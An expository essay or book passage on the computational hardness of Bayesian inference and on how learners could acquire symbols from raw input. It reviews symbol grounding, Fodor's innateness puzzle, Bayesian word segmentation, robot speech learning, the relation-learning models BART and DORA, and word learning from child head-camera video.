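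Researchers have looked for a method that finds the best network without checking them all. *Learning Bayesian Networks is NP-Complete* (Chickering, 1996) considers whether any network with at most K parents per variable exceeds a given score, which measures fit to the data and the prior. A quick method exists when K is 1, but for every larger K the problem is NP-complete (NP-hard and in NP). Chickering's proof uses a single observation, so the problem can be hard even with very little data. *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard* proves that the search remains hard with large samples, even when each variable can have at most three parents.

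Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the number of causal networks to search. Ten blocks and a blicket machine make 11 variables, which allow about 3 × 10²² networks. If a child knows that blocks can activate the machine, and that neither the machine nor another block can turn a block into a blicket, only 1,024 remain. The set-up of blicket experiments gives children most of this knowledge, so the experiments show how children choose among a few networks but little about how they would search a large space. For models that write rules or programs, the search also grows rapidly with the length of the rule or program, so some researchers use a language model to propose candidates.

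### Can a mind approximate its way out?

Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij apply the hardness results to psychology in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011). They observe that many Bayesian models require people to solve NP-hard problems, which would take a brain too long. Modellers usually reply that people only approximate the answer, but approximating can also be NP-hard. One example is finding the most probable explanation, such as the most probable combination of diseases given a patient's symptoms. Finding an explanation whose probability is close to the highest is NP-hard, and so is finding one that is more probable than some fixed threshold, however low. The researchers conclude that "approximation by itself cannot guarantee tractability".

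The problem is hard whatever method is used to solve it, so appealing to Marr's levels does not remove the difficulty. Modellers can fairly say that toddlers need not multiply probabilities, but a neural network or a set of symbolic rules that always gave the same answers as the Bayesian model would face the same obstacle. The argument therefore counts against any theory on which people solve the problem in full generality, whether or not the theory involves Bayes' rule.

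Kwisthout and colleagues also explain that modellers' own programs often run quickly because they work well on some inputs, while the theory is meant to cover all of them. They recommend that modellers state which inputs people can handle, and they see great potential in Bayesian models that specify this.

A model can handle more inputs by considering only a sample of the hypotheses. Lake and Gureckis show that a learner can answer many questions by drawing hypotheses at random from the posterior and counting how many fit each question. In their run of the number game, 73 per cent of the sampled hypotheses included 64, and 36 per cent included both 36 and 64. With 100 independent samples, the typical error in these percentages is at most five percentage points, whether there are 5,000 possible hypotheses or 5 billion.

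Getting the samples is difficult. The simplest method simulates the world from the prior and keeps the cases that match the evidence. In the alarm network, both neighbours phone in only about one simulation in 480, so getting 100 useful samples takes about 48,000 simulations. Each extra piece of evidence makes matches rarer. Better sampling methods exist, but the runs on QMR-DT show that they can fail. The order effects in the number game suggest that people, too, keep only a handful of hypotheses in mind.

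Another option is to train a neural network to estimate the posterior directly. This moves most of the computation into training. McCoy and Griffiths's network, for example, learned in minutes what could take a Bayesian program days. But Dedieu and colleagues point out that networks that predict all the causes in a single pass tend to pick every cause that fits, whereas a Bayesian calculation treats them as competing explanations. If an alarm rings, a burglary or an earthquake would explain it, and both together are very improbable, but such a network tends to pick both. A network that selected causes one at a time might avoid this, but no fast method, trained or otherwise, can be right on every input if the standard assumptions about NP are correct.

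Restricting the problem can avoid the hardness results. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that exact inference is feasible when treewidth is low and each variable has few possible values, and investigates which restrictions make approximation feasible. Such restrictions can produce psychological predictions. In one Bayesian model of how people infer others' goals from their actions, inference is hard in general when someone may have many goals at once, but manageable if one combination is highly probable. People should therefore do worse when many combinations are about equally plausible. If they did well in those cases too, the model would be wrong about what they calculate.

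### Recognising one class among many

Recognising an object is much easier than diagnosing several diseases at once, because the object usually belongs to just one class at a given level. A learner with 1,000 classes therefore has 1,000 hypotheses to compare, whereas 1,000 diseases that can occur together give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations. Bayes' rule requires a likelihood for each class, because its denominator sums over all of them. For the simple classifier with 50 features, that means about 50,000 small calculations, which a computer finishes in a tiny fraction of a second.

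The number of comparisons matters more when each one is elaborate. Bayesian Program Learning keeps five programs for each handwritten character and adjusts them to fit a new image. Choosing among 20 characters this way takes 100 adjustments, and choosing among all 1,623 characters in Omniglot would take 8,115. Sorting the classes into a tree could reduce the number of comparisons. With ten branches at each of three levels, 30 comparisons would be enough for 1,000 classes, but a mistake at the top level would rule out the right answer.

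More classes also mean more chances of confusion, whatever the method. If each wrong class independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking like a better match than the right one, a learner would be wrong about 2 per cent of the time when choosing among 20 classes and about 63 per cent of the time when choosing among 1,000. A low error rate on the 20-character test therefore does not show that a model or a person could pick the right character out of thousands.

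Evidence on word learning is also mostly small in scale. Oudeyer and colleagues report that a typical experiment teaches adults about 20 invented words. Some researchers have simulated how long it would take to learn a full adult vocabulary with simple methods, but they often make the unrealistic assumption that people learn each word independently. QMR-DT involved far more candidates, but experts had supplied its structure and probabilities. Its success at ranking diseases shows that approximate Bayesian inference can handle hundreds of causes once a model exists, but it doesn't show that anyone could learn such a model from a few examples.

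## Whether symbols can be acquired from raw input

The experts who built QMR-DT decided which diseases and symptoms it would cover and named each one. A baby starts without such a list. Before she can notice that a word goes with an object, or ask what causes what, she has to divide a stream of sound into words and a visual scene into objects. This raises two questions that people often confuse: how a learner acquires a new symbol, and what connects that symbol to the things it stands for.

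### The dictionary and the zebra

The second question is the symbol grounding problem. Harnad built on an example by the philosopher John Searle, who imagined himself answering messages in Chinese by following rules about the shapes of the characters. His replies might pass for a native speaker's, but he would not understand them.

Harnad says that learning Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary would be difficult but possible for a reader who already speaks another language. Cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts in a similar way, because they knew one language and had some idea of what people write about. Harnad adds that without a first language, even all the literature ever written in Chinese would not help. He thought the problem of how symbols get their meaning mattered for theories of the mind but not necessarily for engineering, since a machine that performs well using symbols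 alone doesn't need them to mean anything to it.

Harnad's solution starts from two abilities, telling things apart and identifying them. Someone who sees two horses can compare the patterns they cast on the retina and judge how alike they are, without knowing what a horse is. Harnad calls stored copies of these patterns iconic representations. They are not enough to identify something as a horse, because the patterns for horses blend gradually into those for mules and donkeys. For that, the learner needs a filter that keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from whatever she might confuse them with. Harnad calls the result a categorical representation, and the word "horse" is a name for it.

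The learner can then combine names. If she can identify horses and stripes by sight, she could recognise the first zebra she meets after being told that a zebra is a horse with stripes. The word "zebra" is connected to the world through "horse" and "stripes", so only the elementary words need a direct connection.

Harnad left open how the learner finds the right features, but suggested that a neural network could find them by guessing names and being corrected. Networks would then connect names to objects, and a symbolic system would combine the names. This was unusual in 1990, when most of the debate treated networks and symbols as rivals. The proposal explains how symbols are grounded better than it explains where they come from, because the network learns its categories from someone who already has the words.

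### Variables without names

The variable names in a Bayesian network mean something only to the person who drew the graph. If someone renamed the burglary variable "picnic", the network would still assign it a probability of 28 per cent after both neighbours phoned. Models of the blicket experiments likewise start with a variable for each block and one for the machine, so they cannot explain how a child comes to see two blocks and a machine.

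However, the mathematics doesn't require variables to have names. Suppose a network has one hidden variable with two values, and arrows from it to an animal's size and to the sound it makes. The training data contain many large animals that moo and small ones that bark. The best-fitting probability tables will associate one hidden value with large size and mooing and the other with small size and barking, so the two values come to stand for cows and dogs without any labelled animals. If size and sound come from a camera and a microphone, the values are also connected to the world in roughly the way that Harnad's categories are. The modeller still chose to use one hidden variable with two values and to measure size and sound.

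### Fodor's puzzle

The philosopher Jerry Fodor concluded that most concepts expressed by single words are innate, including the concepts of a grandmother and a carburettor. If people acquire concepts by testing hypotheses, he argued, they must be able to think each hypothesis before testing it. To test whether "dax" means "grandmother", a child must already have the concept of a grandmother. Some concepts might be built from others, as "zebra" is in Harnad's example, but Fodor thought that most single-word concepts could not be.

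Bayesian models seem especially vulnerable to this argument because they begin with a list or a grammar of every hypothesis they can ever consider. Perfors, in *Bayesian Models of Cognition* (2012), replies that every learner begins with such a space in the same sense. She distinguishes the latent space, which contains the hypotheses a learner could represent, from the explicit space, which contains those it is actually considering. Similarly, an English typewriter with endless paper could produce *The Tempest*, but not a Vermeer painting or a poem in Russian script. Its latent space is every document it could produce, and its explicit space is the pages already typed, which are the only ones that can be read or edited.

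On this view, learning moves a hypothesis from the latent space into the explicit one and then tests it. Perfors argues that nothing could add to the latent space. Any process that explained how a new hypothesis got in could produce only certain hypotheses, and those would form a larger latent space that was also fixed in advance. The only alternative is that hypotheses appear at random, in which case learning could not be explained. A neural network also has a latent space, which its architecture and learning rule define implicitly. Perfors therefore calls Fodor's conclusion true but trivial, because concepts are innate only in the sense that a brain must be able to represent them.

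She also explains why the concept "carburettor" need not break down into simpler concepts that people could put into words. A mind builds its hypotheses from parts at a different level, much as a typewriter produces documents from keys and ink. Changing the parts can make a new range of hypotheses possible. Hierarchical Bayesian models do something like this when they compare several kinds of structure as well as the particular structures within each kind.

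The reply shows that Fodor's puzzle is no special objection to Bayesian models, but it still leaves the problem of how a child finds the right hypothesis. A monkey at a typewriter with 50 keys would type a given line of 20 characters about once in 10³⁴ attempts, so it matters very little that the line is in the typewriter's latent space. Perfors acknowledges that Bayesian research on efficient search was still at an early stage. She suggests that researchers ask how large a model's latent space is and how strongly its prior favours particular parts of it. A model with two hypotheses has far more built in than one that can consider every possible bell curve.

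Her argument also leaves grounding untouched, since a typewriter can produce the word "dog" without any connection to dogs.

### Finding words in unbroken speech

Speech is a good test of whether a model can find its own units, because people seldom pause between words. Only about 9 per cent of the utterances that adults address to English-learning infants are single words, and nothing marks which ones those are. One statistical clue infants can use is that a sound tends to predict the next one fairly well within a word but poorly at the end of a word. Infants seem to be sensitive to this difference by about seven months.

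Goldwater, Griffiths and Johnson (2009), in *A Bayesian framework for word segmentation*, asked what a learner who made the best possible use of such patterns would conclude. Their first model treats each way of dividing up the speech as a hypothesis. The likelihood does no work, because every division gives back the same sounds when the gaps are removed. The prior does all of it, by describing how a speaker might produce a sequence of words. At each step, the speaker either makes up a new word, sound by sound, or repeats an old one. If she has produced *n* words so far, the probability that the next is new is

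P(new word) = α / (n + α)

where α is a setting that the researchers chose. With α = 20, the chance is 17 per cent after 100 words and 0.2 per cent after 10,000. It never reaches zero, so there is no fixed list of words and the model can always add one. When the speaker repeats an old word, common words are proportionately more likely.

A small example shows why this favours real words. Suppose a learner hears "bigdog", "bigcat" and "bigcup" in a language with 50 equally common sounds, where a new word has an even chance of ending after each sound. A new word of three sounds then has a probability of about one in a million, and a new word of six sounds about one in a trillion. If the learner treats each utterance as one word, she needs three new words of six sounds. If she divides them, she needs four new words of three sounds, "big", "dog", "cat" and "cup", and "big" occurs twice more. The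 divided version is about three billion times as probable, apart from a small correction for where utterances end. A learner with no preference for a small vocabulary would do best to memorise every utterance whole.

Goldwater and colleagues ran the model on 9,790 utterances that adults spoke to children aged 13 to 23 months. The program started with an arbitrary division into words and made 20,000 passes through every possible boundary. At each one, it randomly chose whether to include the boundary, according to its probability given all the others. A second model also assumed that each word helps to predict the next.

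| Assumption about words | Proposed words that were right | Real words found |
|---|---|---|
| Each word is independent of the others | 61.9% | 47.6% |
| Each word helps to predict the next | 75.2% | 69.6% |

The first model nearly always put its boundaries in the right places, but it put in too few, treating phrases such as "what's that" and "do you" as single words. "That" makes up 2.4 per cent of the words in the recordings but 46 per cent of the words that follow "what's". A model that assumes words are independent can account for this only by treating "what'sthat" as one word. To check this explanation, the researchers shuffled all the words in the recordings, which removed the connections between them, and the first model's accuracy rose sharply. Even the second model made a mistake, treating endings such as "-ing" and the plural "-s" as separate words.

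The models found thousands of unmarked words, but they worked from a written transcription, not from sound. The researchers took each word's sounds from a dictionary, so a word was transcribed the same way every time it occurred, and they also marked where each utterance ended. Marking the ends of utterances is realistic because speech has pauses, but the uniform transcription is not, since no one pronounces a word in exactly the same way twice. However, the transcription left out stress and rhythm, which infants can also use.

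### Starting from sound

Errors in recognising sounds make it hard for a learner to find words. If she recognises each sound correctly 80 per cent of the time, she will get all three sounds of "dog" right only about half the time, and will hear the word as many different sequences of sounds. Knowing the words could help her correct these errors, but she has to find the words from the sounds she recognises.

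*Nonparametric Bayesian Double Articulation Analyzer for Direct Language Acquisition from Continuous Speech* (Taniguchi, Nagasaka and Nakashima, 2015) presents a Bayesian model that learns speech sounds and words at the same time. It assumes that a speaker chooses a sequence of words, that each word is a sequence of basic speech sounds, and that each sound lasts for some time and produces a stretch of acoustic signal. The program infers from the signal which sounds and words probably produced it, without being told how many of either there are. An earlier version by Taniguchi and others first sorted the signal into sounds and then grouped the sounds into words, so mistakes in the first step caused mistakes in the second.

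The new model beat the earlier one on recordings of a person speaking sequences of Japanese vowels. It also beat a speech recogniser whose model of sounds had been trained on labelled speech. This is good evidence that Bayesian inference can find discrete units in a continuous signal without labels. However, sequences of vowels are much simpler than a language, and the modellers built in the assumption that speech has two layers, sounds and words.

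Robots can also draw evidence from what they see and touch while someone is speaking. Taniguchi and colleagues describe several such systems. Araki and colleagues built a robot that formed categories of objects and learned their names, and found that grouping the objects helped it divide up the speech, and vice versa. Nakamura and colleagues extended this to a robot that combined sight, hearing and touch, and repeatedly revised both its words and its categories. Taguchi and colleagues had a mobile robot learn place names by pairing what people said with its estimate of where it was. Nearly all these robots started with a speech recogniser that had learned basic sounds from labelled examples, so they discovered words but not the sounds that make them up.

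A robot that links its word for cups to the sight and feel of cups has gone some way towards grounding it. Taniguchi, Nagai and colleagues (2015), in *Symbol Emergence in Robotics*, argue that Harnad posed the grounding problem badly. He started with a finished system of symbols and asked how to attach it to the world, whereas human symbols change over time and belong to a community. A robot may group mugs with cups or keep them apart, but what "cup" means depends on how people use the word. The paper cites Luc Steels, who distinguished the symbols inside a computer from the meaningful symbols that people share. On the paper's view, a robot has to learn from its sensors and also adjust its private categories through conversation. This seems a useful addition to Harnad's account more than a refutation of it, because a robot that could not pick out cups would have no category of cups to adjust.

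### Relations from lists of features

A learner needs more than words for objects, since rules and analogies also depend on relations such as "larger" and "above". Two models show how a learner might acquire relations without starting with them.

Lu, Chen and Holyoak (2012) presented a model called BART in *Bayesian analogy with relational transformations*. BART describes an animal as a list of numbers and learns comparisons such as "larger" and "fiercer" from pairs of animals. It represents a relation as a set of weights, one for each feature of each animal. Suppose the weight is 5 for the first animal's size, −5 for the second animal's size, and 0 for every other feature. A horse of size 0.8 and a dog of size 0.5 then score 5 × 0.8 − 5 × 0.5 = 1.5, which the logistic function converts into a probability of 0.82 that the horse is larger.

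BART learns these weights by keeping a probability distribution over their possible values and revising it by Bayes' rule after each example. It takes its prior for a comparison from simpler categories it has already learned, such as "large animals", which helps it learn from few examples. By matching the weights of different relations, it could solve analogies such as "larger is to smaller as fiercer is to meeker".

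BART therefore shows that Bayesian updating can produce a relation that was not in its input. But the input was far from raw. People had rated the animals' features, or a program had extracted them from large amounts of text, and every training pair was labeled as an example of the relation.

The second model learns from pictures without such labels. *A Theory of Relation Learning and Cross-Domain Generalization* (2022) extends the 2008 model DORA by replacing its ready-made size comparator with a circuit that depends on timing. When two objects differ in size, the unit for the larger one fires first. Some cells in the circuit respond to early firing, others to late firing, and others to two units firing together. Each group of cells activates features that initially have no meaning but come to represent "more", "less" and "same". The circuit does not depend on what the values measure, so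 it works equally well for height, width and position.

Doumas and colleagues showed the model 150 scenes of two to five shapes without feedback. After about 1,000 rounds of comparison, it had learned all 15 relations in the scenes, including "above", "wider" and "same size". When they described each object on 50 dimensions instead of 5, it needed about 10,000 rounds, so the number of rounds grew in proportion to the number of dimensions.

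### From one video game to another

They then tested whether these relations help with a new task. In the video game Breakout, the player moves a paddle left and right to hit a ball towards a wall of bricks. In Pong, the paddle moves up and down and the player tries to get the ball past an opponent. The model learned relations from Breakout screens, then learned by trial and error which move to make in each situation, such as moving right when the ball is to the right of the paddle.

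After learning Breakout, DORA compared the moves available in that game with those in Pong. Moving right increases the paddle's horizontal position and moving up increases its vertical position, so DORA matched the two moves. It inferred that it should move up when the ball is above the paddle, and it played well in its first game. Four neural networks that had learned Breakout scored nothing in Pong, although three of them received the same object descriptions as DORA. When the researchers disrupted the timing that links roles to objects, DORA no longer transferred what it had learned.

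The networks also lost most of their skill at Breakout after training on Pong, while DORA kept its skill. This comparison is less informative, because DORA did no further learning on Pong that could have overwritten what it knew.

DORA's success depended on two kinds of help. First, a separate program found the objects by looking for closed outlines, and recorded each one's position, size and colour. This is a reasonable starting point because it is a crude version of abilities that human vision has. Second, and harder to justify, Doumas and colleagues told the model which relations mattered for playing, namely where the ball was relative to the paddle and how the ball had just moved. With three possibilities for each, and three possible moves, the model had to learn about only 27 combinations. They acknowledge that a full account would have to explain how a player picks out the relevant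 relations from a very large set.

### What one child saw and heard

The models so far learned from vowel sequences, simple shapes, animals described by ratings, or written transcriptions. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong and colleagues (2024) instead trained a neural network on 61 hours of video and what people said in it. The video came from a head-mounted camera that a child wore from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to give similar internal codes to video frames and words that occurred together, and different codes to those that did not.

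The researchers then gave the network a word and four pictures, and it chose the right one about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. It could also apply some words to pictures of objects that looked different from those in the child's home. Ordinary associative learning can therefore ground many common nouns in one child's experience, without built-in assumptions about what words mean.

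One child's recordings might have been unusually easy to learn from, so Vong and Lake (2025) used more than 500 hours of video from three children in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input*. Networks of several designs, each trained on one child's recordings, learned to link words with objects, although what they learned differed from child to child.

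Unlike Taniguchi's speech model, these networks handled cluttered, realistic scenes, but they received words as text, transcribed by people in the first study and by speech recognition software in the second. They therefore didn't have to learn where one word ends and the next begins, or that two pronunciations belong to the same word. They also couldn't pick things up, point at them and see how people respond, as toddlers do.

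### Labels in the input

Bayesian networks like the burglar alarm cannot get symbols from raw input, because someone has already listed and named their variables and values. Bayesian inference in general does not have this limit. The word models by Goldwater and colleagues and the speech model by Taniguchi and colleagues are Bayesian, and they add new units as needed to fit the data.

Models that don't use Bayes' rule have the same limit. DORA received its objects from a separate program, and the networks trained on children's recordings received their words ready-made. The structural alignment program that simulated the infant experiments received syllables with marks showing which ones matched. Even Bayesian Program Learning, which starts from images of handwriting, has strokes built in as the parts of a character. Any model that receives labelled inputs leaves the labels unexplained, whatever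 method it uses to learn from them.

If Perfors is right, every learner must start with something, so the fair test of a model is whether a newborn could plausibly start with what the model is given. Sensitivity to edges, loudness or pauses passes easily, but a written transcription or advice about which relations matter in a game does not.

Each model also covers only part of the process. To learn the pattern ABB from sound, an infant would have to find the syllables in "wo fe fe", notice that the last two match although they never sound exactly alike, and treat "fe" as one example of something that could be any syllable. Taniguchi's speech model addresses the first step, DORA's circuit might address the second, and models that learn programs with variables address the third.
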